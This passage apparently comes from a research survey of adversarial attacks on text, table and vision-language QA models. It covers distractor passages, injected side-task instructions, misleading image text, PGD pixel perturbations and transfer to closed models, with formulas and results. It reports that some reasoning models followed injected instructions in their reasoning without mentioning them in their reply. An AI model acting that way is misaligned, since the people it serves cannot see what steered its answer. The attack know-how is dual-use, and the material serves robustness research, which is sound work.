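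In one case, the question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor described a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with the second film, although the passage described the belief as incorrect. The model picked a film title next to the song's name and did not account for the words that ruled it out, which is much the same mistake as answering "Central Park".

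Amiraz and colleagues found that passages ranked similarly across models by how distracting they were, which agrees with the transfer of AddSent sentences. The size of the effect could still differ greatly between models. The passage about the wrong film scored 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Better search made the problem worse, because irrelevant passages that a good search system ranks highly tend to resemble relevant ones, and so mislead the model too.

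### Distractors and reasoning models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found very large accuracy losses in some reasoning models after adding either a random document or a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for the particular question. The table shows accuracy on two datasets whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Model | MultihopRAG: none / random / hard | Musique: none / random / hard |
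|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8 / 66.0 / 29.0 | 70.0 / 68.0 / 16.2 |

Hard negatives lowered Gemini's score on MultihopRAG by 51 points, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by fewer than five. On the same dataset, DeepSeek-R1 did worse with a random document than with a tailored one.

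The paper's headline drop of up to 80% exaggerates the typical loss. It comes from a small model's harmonic mean over eleven tests, including tests of tool use and alignment. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, and this model scored 0.8% on one tool-use test with hard negatives. Its ordinary average still fell by 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%.

Accuracy also fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that extra reasoning lowers accuracy further when distractors are present. It may, but questions that are already difficult for a model could also lead to longer reasoning.

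It is also unclear how many of the hard negatives are distractors in Jia and Liang's sense. Lee and colleagues filtered out text that would help a model answer, whereas Jia and Liang's crowd workers rejected text that conflicted with the right answer. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) distinguish documents that contradict a correct one from those that don't. If one document says that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world, a conflicting document gives that title to Taipei 101, and a negated one says that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest. The document they call adversarial is about a different subject and does not contradict the first.

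Of the three documents, only the adversarial one resembles an AddSent sentence. With either of the other two, the evidence is contradictory, so a careful reader might decline to answer. Won and colleagues count declining as the right response to all three, but that seems too cautious for the adversarial document, which leaves the answer intact.

Adding documents also makes the input longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. *MUDDLE* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of distraction by surrounding a source document with two or four others, either on a similar topic or random. A program checks that the similar documents don't contain the answer. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) instead keeps the total length fixed and varies the proportion of hard distractors. The first 10% caused a disproportionate share of the total loss in accuracy, so an attacker may gain little by adding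 more.

### Text that gives the model another task

An AddSent sentence contains no instructions. A model misled by it still attempts the question but uses the wrong evidence. Other attacks insert a second task, such as an unrelated mathematics problem, and instruct the model to do it. Text inserted this way need not resemble an answer or share any words with the question.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested side tasks that conflicted with the original one, so that a model couldn't do both. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell 9 to 14 points from 99.0%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 89.2% to below 1%, a much larger loss than the 60% maximum given in the paper's abstract.

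R1's accuracy was also below 1% when the inserted text gave ordinary commands with no problem to solve, so the difficulty of the side task can't be the main reason for the drop. The model was apparently following instructions from the wrong source, which could happen even if it understood passages perfectly.

The two kinds of attack also need different tests. In AddSent, the passage determines the right answer, and a wrong answer can usually be traced to the added sentence. Before testing a side task, the researcher must decide whose instructions the model should follow. The final answer also may not show whether the model followed the inserted instructions. Zhang and colleagues found models that followed them in their reasoning without mentioning them in the reply.

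## Distracting objects, writing and columns added to images and tables

Attackers can add distractors to images and tables, just as they add distracting sentences to passages. They can edit an irrelevant object into a photograph, supply an extra image, put misleading writing in a picture, or add a column or row to a table. As in AddSent, the original evidence and the right answer stay the same, so a model that changes its answer has used material it should have ignored.

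In the medal example, the answer to "Which nation won the most gold medals?" is Norland. For each kind of distractor, the table gives a fair example and a similar addition that would make the test invalid.

| Kind | Fair distractor | Addition that spoils the test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A large Estmark flag beside the scoreboard | A flag that covers Norland's row |
| Extra image | A photograph of the athletes' village | A scoreboard from the previous games |
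| Writing in the picture | A sticker on the frame with the word "Estmark" | A banner with the words "Estmark: most gold medals" |
| Extra column | "Gold at previous games" | A second column headed "Gold", with different numbers |
| Extra row | "Total", with 20 gold medals | A fourth nation with 12 gold medals |

The flag over Norland's row removes evidence, and the fourth nation changes the answer. The other three additions in the last column make two answers possible. A researcher can check an extra image by asking the question about that image alone and rejecting the image if it could support an answer.

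### Objects, handwriting and extra sentences

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) compared distractors in the image with distractors in the question. They built Idis, a two-part collection of more than 277,000 images.

One part starts from 4,050 photographs, each with a single prominent object from one of nine classes, such as dog, fish or vehicle. The question asks which class describes the main object. An image generator added one to four objects to each photograph. For a picture of a bird, a birdcage is "aligned" because it is associated with the right answer, a tyre is "conflicting" because it is associated with another class, and an umbrella is "irrelevant". In a separate version, the researchers wrote the names of wrong classes on the photographs. People inspected the edited pictures and had 367 of 48,600 remade,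 for reasons such as a hidden or missing main object.

The other part uses 3,152 mathematics problems with diagrams. The researchers left each diagram unchanged and placed other figures, tables or handwritten formulas in a blank area added to its right. In another version, they left the image alone and inserted sentences into the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these sentences and was told to mention plausible extra angles, lengths or relationships that would not affect the answer. Only the mathematics problems allow a comparison of all three forms, because the wording of the photograph question never changes.

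The researchers tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B-RL. They collected five responses to each question, sorted them by length, and measured accuracy separately for the shortest responses, the second-shortest, and so on. Each group contains one response to every question, so differences between groups can't arise because hard questions get longer responses.

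Adding objects to the image lowered accuracy at any given response length but barely changed how long the responses were. Adding writing to the image had much the same effect. Adding distracting sentences to the question lowered accuracy and also made the models reason for longer. The next table shows how often Qwen3-VL mentioned the distractors when it worked through the mathematics problems.

| Distractors | Responses that mention them | Mentions per response | Share of words in sentences about them |
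|---|---|---|---|
| One in the image | 24.7% | 4.7 | 2.5% |
| Four in the image | 25.6% | 4.8 | 2.5% |
| One sentence in the question | 94.6% | 48.6 | 22.8% |
| Four sentences in the question | 97.3% | 105.6 | 35.7% |

When the number of added sentences rose from one to four, the average response grew from 2,558 words to 3,181. Of the 623 extra words, 553 were in sentences that mentioned a distractor, but by a stricter count of the relevant phrases, distractors account for only 41% of the increase. With photographs, responses shortened slightly, from 397 tokens with one added object to 361 with four.

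Bae and colleagues suggest that a model can return to a sentence in the question throughout its reasoning, and that each time it repeats the sentence, it has more text to work through. They think the model reads an image more or less once, so an extra object changes which details it picks up without giving it more to discuss.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of putting a distraction in the text rather than the image, because the distractions also differed in relevance. Claude wrote each sentence to sound relevant to its problem, while the handwritten formulas came from unrelated collections and the extra figures stood apart from the diagram. A claim about another angle in the triangle seems more useful for solving the problem than a stray formula in the margin, so a model may be more likely to process it. Writing the same sentences into the image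 would make the comparison fairer.

Another result in the paper shows that visual distractors can also coincide with longer reasoning. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against land or water, models had to decide whether each bird was a waterbird or a landbird. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 76.4% when the background conflicted with the bird and 93.6% when the two matched, and its responses were 31% longer when they conflicted. Responses from the other three models were 36%, 46% and 3% longer. The two groups contain different pictures, so harder birds might account for some of the difference, but the longer responses do not fit the pattern in Idis.

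Image size also complicates the comparison between the original and edited photographs. The originals are 224 pixels wide and the edited ones are 1,024, and Bae and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL reasons at greater length about smaller images. Unless they enlarged the originals before testing, the difference in size could hide some of the extra reasoning caused by the first added object. It can't affect the comparison between one added object and four, because all the edited photographs are the same width.

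Editing a photograph may also change its right answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly identified a ray as a fish, but answered "vehicle" when a tyre appeared beside it, because it judged the tyre more prominent. The inspectors checked that the original object was still visible, but people might no longer call it the main one.

### Adding whole images

Adding an extra image avoids that problem because the relevant picture needs no editing. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added as many as five images to each of 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, which cover counting, spatial relations and other aspects of perception. They tested the open models Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

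The researchers took steps to keep the tests valid. They reworded questions that referred to "the image", and used the new wording even when there was only one image. For computer-generated scenes, they used scene descriptions to exclude any distractor that could answer the question. For three other benchmarks, they used a model to check each candidate image separately and reject any that contained an object named in the question or could support an answer. The fifth benchmark came with its own distractors. Where a question referred to an object in a coloured box, they drew similar boxes on the extra images so that a model couldn't find the relevant image just by looking for a box.

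Each question was asked several times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Average accuracy across these orders fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and by 13.3 points with five. Under worst-case scoring across the orders, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 70.7% with no extra images to 51.4% with five.

Some of this loss could come from the longer input alone, so the researchers replaced the extra images with black ones of the same size. Five black images lowered average accuracy by only 3.2 points, so about three-quarters of the original loss came from what the images showed.

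A model might also answer from the wrong image. When asked to choose the relevant image out of six, LLaVA-OneVision was right 26–34% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 17% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL was right 82–99% of the time, so poor selection can't explain most of its errors. The table shows the results when the prompt named the relevant image, and when the researchers kept only the image Qwen2.5-VL had chosen.

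| Benchmark | No extra images | Five extra images | Five extra, relevant one named | Only the chosen image kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, comparing sizes | 87.7% | 67.7% | 79.3% | 87.1% |
| What'sUp, spatial relations | 97.1% | 74.1% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| CV-Bench, mixed | 78.3% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 74.7% |
| MIMIC, counting | 74.6% | 69.3% | 65.8% | 73.9% |
| BLINK, mixed | 64.8% | 58.8% | 54.5% | 61.2% |
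| **Average** | **80.5%** | **67.4%** | **69.7%** | **76.7%** |

Huynh and colleagues emphasise that naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost on average. It recovered 58% of the loss on CLEVR and just under half on What'sUp, but lowered accuracy on the other three benchmarks. Knowing where to look shouldn't make a question harder, so the new prompt, which was longer and gave different instructions about the form of the answer, probably did some harm itself. The researchers didn't try this prompt with a single image, which would have shown how much the prompt itself lowered accuracy. The 2.3 points therefore probably understate how much knowing which image to use helps a model.

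On every benchmark, removing the irrelevant images worked better than naming the relevant one. On CLEVR, removing them restored nearly all the lost accuracy. This suggests that irrelevant images interfere even when a model can identify the relevant one, but the prompt also changed, which leaves some doubt about how much.

### Blocking connections inside the model

Knockout experiments avoid the problem because they leave the prompt unchanged. Vision-language models of this kind process images and text as one sequence of tokens, in a series of layers. In each layer, a token takes in information from earlier tokens through attention. If token $i$ gives token $j$ the score $s_{ij}$, the weight it places on information from $j$ is

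$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

An attention knockout sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero without changing the model's parameters. Suppose a word in the question gives a weight of 0.1 to the relevant image, 0.2 to the extra images and 0.7 to everything else. If a researcher blocks the extra images, the weight on the relevant image grows to 0.125 and the weight on everything else grows to 0.875, because the weights must add up to one.

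Huynh and colleagues applied knockouts to nine middle layers of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL, with five extra images in each input. They tested this on 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly only without the extra images, and on 4,118 that it had answered correctly both with and without them.

| Blocked connection | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From the extra images to everything else | 56% | 5% |
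| From the extra images to all text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From the extra images to the final position only | 3% | 2% |
| From everything earlier to each image | 10% | 57% |

The model produces its answer at the final position, but blocking the extra images' connections to that position corrected very few errors. Blocking their connections to the text corrected almost as many as blocking all their connections. The interference therefore seems to pass from the extra images into the text, and from there to the answer. Blocking the images' connections to the text in just the first nine layers corrected only 19% of errors, and doing so in just the last ten corrected 7%.

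If blocking an attention connection corrects the model's answer, that is evidence that the connection contributed to the error, since nothing else about the input or model has changed. Measuring attention alone can't establish this, because a model may attend to something that has no effect on its answer. But blocking a connection also increases the attention weight on everything that remains, including the relevant image, so some corrections may come from that increase.

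The experiment also doesn't quite isolate the question, because the text after the images includes the answer options, the formatting instructions and the final position. Separate measurements do support a role for the question and its options, whose tokens gave 10–15% of their attention to images. The relevant image's share of this attention fell from 57–66% with one extra image to 23–39% with five. Blocking all the extra images' connections in every layer repaired only 76% of errors, so something else must account for the rest, perhaps the position of the tokens in a longer input. The researchers applied knockouts only to Qwen2.5-VL.

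The last row of the table is a poor comparison. This block cuts every image, including the relevant one, off from everything before it. Its designers used it while training a model, but the model here was not trained with it.

Bae and colleagues used a similar method to study the reasoning that Qwen3-VL wrote about conflicting objects. Accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of the visual details in the reasoning belonged to added objects, and close to zero when more than half did. A model that had already settled on "vehicle" would also write more about the tyre, so this pattern doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the answer. To test this, the researchers stopped the final answer from attending to words about the added objects, and accuracy rose. It fell when they blocked words about the main object. The written reasoning therefore seems to influence the answer.

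### Misleading writing in images

Misleading writing in a picture can override what the picture shows. Early demonstrations used CLIP, a model that matches images with labels and may classify an object by the words on a note stuck to it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models on a benchmark called SCAM.

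*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) gives more recent question-answering results on SCAM and two other collections, SceneTAP and SELF. In SceneTAP, a program plans the wording and placement of text to suit the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model generates misleading text for each picture. The table shows accuracy with the writing present.

| Model | SCAM, synthetic writing | SCAM, real writing | SceneTAP | SELF |
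|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2% | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 86.8% | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.6% | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini gave almost no wrong answers on SCAM but got nearly half of SELF wrong. The damage depends so much on the choice of words and pictures that an average over all three collections is not very informative. SELF also dominates any overall figure because it supplies more than half of the test cases. These results measure accuracy with the writing present, not the drop in accuracy it caused, so some of the errors would probably have occurred without it.

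To find out why the writing misleads models, the researchers altered it in 600 pictures and tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. The two models averaged 88.9% accuracy on the clean pictures and 57.1% on those with the misleading writing. Blurring, fading, tilting or shrinking the words, or changing the font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the words, making them meaningless or replacing them with a neutral term raised it to 86.6%. Most of the drop in accuracy must therefore come from what the words mean. However, the changes in appearance were mild, and enough blur would have made the words unreadable, which would have had the same effect as deleting them.

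### Extra columns and rows

A table can gain a distracting column without losing any of its original cells. For RobuT, Zhao and colleagues searched a large database of web tables for the three most relevant to each original table. Annotators chose columns that fitted the subject and inserted them at random positions. These are the results on WikiTableQuestions:

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Robustness accuracy |
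|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 48.9% → 47.1% | 89.3% |
| TableFormer | 51.9% → 48.7% | 83.5% |
| TAPEX | 57.4% → 50.4% | 80.1% |
| OmniTab | 61.6% → 57.2% | 84.8% |
| GPT-3 | 41.3% → 36.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-3's 4.5-point drop means it answered about nine fewer of its 200 sampled questions correctly. GPT-3.5-turbo's robustness accuracy, 86.1%, was almost the same as GPT-3's.

Adding a column also shifts some of the existing ones, which could cause errors by itself. TAPEX lost 5.9 points when Zhao and colleagues only shuffled the columns, so moved columns could explain much of its 7-point loss here. GPT-3 lost 0.9 points from shuffling and TableFormer 0.2, which suggests the added material was the main problem for those two.

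*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark in which models write and run code to analyse spreadsheets and other data files. It tested eight models on twelve kinds of change that preserve the answer. Three of these add distractors: a column with a similar name but a different meaning, a set of columns that seem related to the task, and rows explicitly marked as not being observations. A panel of experts voted on whether each altered file was valid, and the benchmark kept only files with at least 90% approval.

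With all twelve changes included and results averaged over the two source datasets, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.1% of its originally correct answers, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, lost 37.0%. The marked rows caused the largest losses for each of the eight models.

The way programs handle tables probably explains why added rows are so harmful. A query that sorts the medal table by gold doesn't use an extra column, but it processes every row unless the model filters some out. To keep a "Total" row from ranking above Norland, the model has to detect that the row isn't a nation and write a condition to exclude it.

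Shi and colleagues also tested additions that make the evidence unreliable, including duplicate headers for different columns and contradictory values for the same fact. In these cases, a model should decline to answer or ask for clarification. The models averaged 0.46 points on a scale that gives 100 for a full refusal and 50 for a partial one. If someone added a second "Gold" column to the medal table, a current model would probably pick one of the two and answer without mentioning the conflict.

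### What makes a distractor effective

A distracting sentence in a passage is most effective when it shares words with the question and offers an answer of the right type. Writing in an image seems to work similarly. Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading words in 1,810 cases with words that varied in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they fitted the picture. For a question about the colour of a cloth, "red" is relevant whether or not anything in the picture is red.

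Accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with question-relevant words that didn't fit the picture than with relevant words that did, but fit made little difference for irrelevant words. On the medal scoreboard, a sticker with the word "Suvania" should therefore do more harm than one with the word "umbrella", because only "Suvania" is a possible answer.

Objects share no words with the question, but they can still suggest an answer. In the Idis photographs, conflicting objects did the most damage, while aligned ones did little or none. But in the mathematics problems, unrelated tables did the most damage. Bae and colleagues suspect this is because a table beside a geometry diagram was unfamiliar to the models.

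The visual prominence of a distracting object also affects accuracy, though the measured effect is fairly small. In a test with objects pasted into photographs at three sizes, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 96.1% with small objects to 94.0% with large ones, and R1-OneVision's fell from 92.9% to 88.3%.

In tables, the closest equivalent to shared words is a similar column header, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. RobuT's annotators chose columns by subject and didn't vary how closely the headers resembled the right one. Shi and colleagues put similarly named columns in their mildest group of changes, along with reordered rows and columns. The group containing the marked rows and decoy columns was 2.8 times as effective, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similar names.

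Row names can also be confusingly similar. In an example from *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a table of charitable donations grows from five rows and three columns to 308 rows and seven columns. The question is about two people, Eve and Eli, and rows with very similar names appear right next to theirs. A program that searches for the exact name "Eve" would still find the right row, but a model reading the table as text could easily take the number from the row beside it.

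## Pixel changes too small to see

Added objects, stickers and extra columns are visible, but an attacker who controls an image file can also change its pixel values by amounts too small to notice. The attacker chooses these changes so that together they produce a wrong answer. For example, the photograph of the scoreboard still shows Norland with nine gold medals, but the model answers "Estmark".

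### The problem and the gradient step

Let $x$ be the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the correct answer and $f$ the model. The loss $L$ measures the model's error, for example as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\,q),\,a\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } j$$

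Here $j$ runs over all the numbers in the image, so no colour value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually write the bound as a fraction of 255, so 8/255 allows each value to rise or fall by up to 8.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, but the gradient gives a good approximation. The fast gradient sign method takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many:

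$$x_{k+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k,q),a)\big)\Big)$$

The sign is +1 where raising a value would increase the loss and −1 where lowering it would. Every value therefore moves by the same amount, $\alpha$. Clipping then limits each value's total change from the original to at most $\varepsilon$. The table shows the fifth step for three invented values, with $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=8$.

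| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Permitted range | 112–128 | 56–72 | 192–208 |
| After four steps | 128 | 60 | 204 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | −0.50 | +0.002 |
| After moving by 2 | 130 | 58 | 206 |
| After clipping | 128 | 58 | 206 |

To get a particular wrong answer, such as "Estmark", the attacker replaces $a$ in the loss with that answer and moves each pixel value in the opposite direction, to lower the loss.

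The changes do so much damage because there are so many of them, up to 338,688 per picture for LLaVA-1.5. Suppose that changing any one value by 1 changes the loss by only 0.00001. If they all move by 2 in the harmful direction, the loss rises by about 6.8, which cuts the probability of the correct answer to about a thousandth of what it was. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by about 0.01. (The calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant, which is only roughly true.)

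### Why words and cells are different

Gradients help less with words, because slightly shifting the numbers that represent a word usually gives a result that matches no real word. VQA questions also contain very few words to change. *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 6.21 words per question in VQA v2.

Even the smallest change to a number in a table cell is visible and alters a fact. An attacker should be able to avoid this problem when a system reads the table as an image, by changing pixels instead.

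The closest text equivalent of a small pixel change uses the gradient to choose among real words. In VQAttack, the language model BERT proposes replacements for each content word that fit its context. The program shifts the vector representing the original word along the gradient and ranks the candidates by how close they are to the shifted position. It accepts the highest-ranked candidate that keeps the question at least 0.95 similar to the original, as scored by a separate model that compares sentences. A high score doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "Silver" fits the context of "Which nation won the most gold medals?" as well as "gold" does, and a measure of overall similarity could miss the difference.

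An attacker can also change characters, for instance by replacing a Latin letter in "Norland" with a Cyrillic one. The two letters look the same to a person, but the model may split the altered name into unfamiliar tokens. The attacker still has to pick from a short list of replacements and can't adjust a letter by small amounts.

### Choosing the wrong answer in 2017

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) tried to make two VQA systems give answers chosen by the attacker. One was MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge. The other was N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question. The researchers wanted to know whether this made it harder to attack.

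Their method raises the probability of the attacker's chosen answer, lowers that of the model's current answer, and penalises changes to the image only when they come close to a limit. The limit was a root-mean-square difference of 20 on the 0–255 scale, and the average difference was below 10. Individual pixel values could change by much more, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a per-pixel bound.

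| Chosen answers | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible, selected by hand (100 cases) | 100% | 100% |
| From real question-answer pairs (30,000 cases) | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| From a different type of question, such as a colour for "how many" | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The abstract gives a success rate above 90%, which holds only when the chosen answer suits the question. The paper also presents its method as much better than an earlier one by Carlini and Wagner, but on the 30,000 cases the new method succeeded less than one percentage point more often. Its clearer advantage was that the models gave the chosen answers with higher probability.

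The choice of image hardly mattered. In another test, the researchers tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images. For each model, the attack succeeded on every image with nine of the pairs and on none with the tenth. MCB never answered "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, and N2NMN never answered "japan" when asked who had manufactured a plane.

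Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior. They asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary images, and found that they could force a model to give any answer it had given at least once. N2NMN gave fewer different answers, so the attacker had fewer to choose from.

An attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen answer can still make the model answer wrongly. When the researchers tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?", its most probable answer became "yes", at 4.2%, which would have been enough for an attacker who wanted any wrong answer.

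The altered images also changed the models' attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each part of a picture. In one example, both models' attention was on a stop sign when they answered a question about it. After the attack, their attention was on a street sign, and they answered as if the stop sign were a one-way sign. The paper's three such examples are enough to establish that attention offers no reliable protection, but they don't show whether the shift in attention caused the wrong answers.

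Of 100 images made to fool MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and of 100 made to fool N2NMN, 60 also fooled MCB. The researchers think these rates are high because both systems used ResNet-152 to extract image features.

### Attacking a model through its relatives

VQAttack tests more thoroughly whether attacks transfer from one model to another. Developers often start from a public model pre-trained on images and captions, then train it further to answer questions. Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker has one such pre-trained model and knows nothing about the model under attack. The attack changes the image by up to 16/255 and may also change words in the question.

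The attack alters the image so that the source model's internal features move away from those of the original. It also uses ChatGPT to combine the question and its correct answer into a statement, which in the medal example might be "Norland won the most gold medals." It then hides "Norland" and changes the image so that the source model can't fill the gap, a task that many of these models learned in pre-training. At intervals it alters the image again and swaps words in the question.

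The researchers tested the attack on questions that all five models answered correctly before it. The next table shows how often the attack caused a wrong answer on VQA v2. Where the source and target have the same name, the target is the source model after further training on questions.

| Source | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMo-Base | VLMo-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.0% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 25.7% | 26.0% |
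| ALBEF | 21.6% | 75.2% | 61.3% | 42.3% | 26.0% |
| TCL | 21.8% | 58.4% | 76.5% | 47.5% | 30.5% |
| VLMo-Base | 18.7% | 48.1% | 43.6% | 75.0% | 30.8% |
| VLMo-Large | 13.1% | 37.5% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

Images altered to fool one model are most likely to fool another when the two models are similar. ALBEF and TCL have the same structure, and images made on one fooled the other about 60% of the time. The rate was 13–30% between ViLT and the other models, which differ more. One of the two 26.0% figures for VLMo-Large is probably a copying error, because the published results for ViLT and ALBEF against that model agree in six of seven columns.

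The contribution of each part is less clear. For images made on TCL and tried on VLMo-Base, Yin and colleagues chart the success rate as each part is added, but don't print the values. Using features that combine image and text, rather than image features alone, made a significant difference. The hidden-answer step and the joint step each added more, but the joint step changes the image again as well as the words, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of the words. In another test, with ViLT as the target, the hidden-answer step slightly lowered the success rate.

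Results for other methods on the same two models suggest that changing the image contributes more to an attack's success than changing the question. Two attacks that changed only the question succeeded 3.8% and 7.5% of the time, while the best earlier attack on the image alone reached 23.9%. An earlier attack on both reached 18.3%, so changing the question as well doesn't always help. VQAttack reached 47.5%.

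### Accuracy losses in vision-language models

Very small pixel changes can mislead some vision-language models. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) ran PGD against LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the model's own gradients. With a bound of 2/255, the model's accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 86.2% to 44.5%. Quadrupling the bound to 8/255 lowered it further, to 39%. The 13B version fell from 88.6% to 59.3% at 2/255.

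Accuracy may level off near 40% because systems can guess many answers without the picture. Agrawal and colleagues' question-only system scored 43.0% on VQA v2, although the two figures come from different systems and test questions.

Newer open models did better. Under what was reportedly the same attack, InternVL3-2B scored 69.6% and Ovis2-4B scored 88.0%. The researchers don't give these models' scores on unaltered images alongside, but Ovis2 can't have lost more than 12 points. It isn't clear whether Ovis2 resists such changes in general or whether this attack was poorly suited to it.

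Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found that it is much easier to make a model describe an image wrongly than to make it give a particular wrong description. They asked four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to describe images rather than answer questions about them. With pixel changes bounded at about 13/255, at least 93% of altered images produced a description with a different meaning. Attempts to make a model describe another, randomly chosen image succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

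### One image, many questions

An attacker often doesn't know what somebody will ask about an image. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, tested attacks under this condition, using 32 images and 50 questions about each. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, scored 78.0% on the unaltered images. An attack built around one of the questions lowered the model's score over all 50 to 57.1%, and an attack that used all 50 lowered it to 42.4%.

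Their own attack, QAVA, did nearly as well without any of those questions. Using ten random questions unrelated to the image, it lowered the score to 44.9% with a bound of 8/255. The score was 48.9% at 4/255 and 38.9% at 16/255. QAVA disrupts the features that the model extracts from the image, before they reach the language model, rather than targeting the final answer. All later answers depend on those features, which probably explains why the questions used in the attack hardly matter.

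The pixel changes lowered accuracy less on yes/no questions (from 94.3% to 73.8%) than on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers (from 67.0% to 22.1%). A model that can no longer use the image still has a 50% chance of guessing a yes/no answer correctly.

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the harder goal of making one altered image produce the same fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", to any question. Ordinary PGD could often force the reply to the question used in the attack, but usually failed when the question changed. They noticed that in successful attacks the model gave more attention to the image than to the text while it wrote its reply, and that this pattern broke down when an attack failed on a new question.

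They therefore added a penalty to the loss. With $\bar A_{\text{img}}$ and $\bar A_{\text{txt}}$ as the average attention that a word of the reply gives to the image tokens and the text tokens, the penalty applies whenever

$$\frac{\bar A_{\text{img}}}{\bar A_{\text{txt}}} < 1.5$$

The table shows how often a model gave exactly the chosen reply, with a bound of 16/255.

| Model and attack | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
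|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B, PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B, Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

In a separate test on InternVL-2.5, removing the attention penalty lowered the success rate on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. This is much stronger evidence than the 2017 attention maps because it comes from changing the attention term and measuring the effect.

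The results also suggest that the language prior offers less protection than it did in 2017. Xu and colleagues could rarely force an answer that didn't suit the question. Wang and colleagues tried to force five replies with unrelated content and usually succeeded, perhaps because a model that writes free text can produce any sentence. But a refusal is a possible reply to almost any question, so some of their replies were less out of place than others.

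### Transfer to closed models

Attacks on closed commercial models mostly depend on transfer from open ones. The evidence on transfer between open models is mixed. QAVA images made on one version of InstructBLIP lowered another version's score almost as much as a direct attack. On LLaVA-1.5, which has a different image encoder, they lowered the score from 78.3% to between 63.9% and 68.8%. This loss is still substantial, and larger than AddAny's poor transfer between reading systems might suggest.

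Xu, Luo and Liu tested three closed models on images altered to fool LLaVA. GPT-5 answered 81% of the VQA v2 questions correctly, Claude 82% and Gemini 76%. Without scores on the original images, we can't tell how much the changes lowered accuracy. The drop can't exceed 24 points for any of the models, and it is probably smaller because no model is perfect on this dataset.

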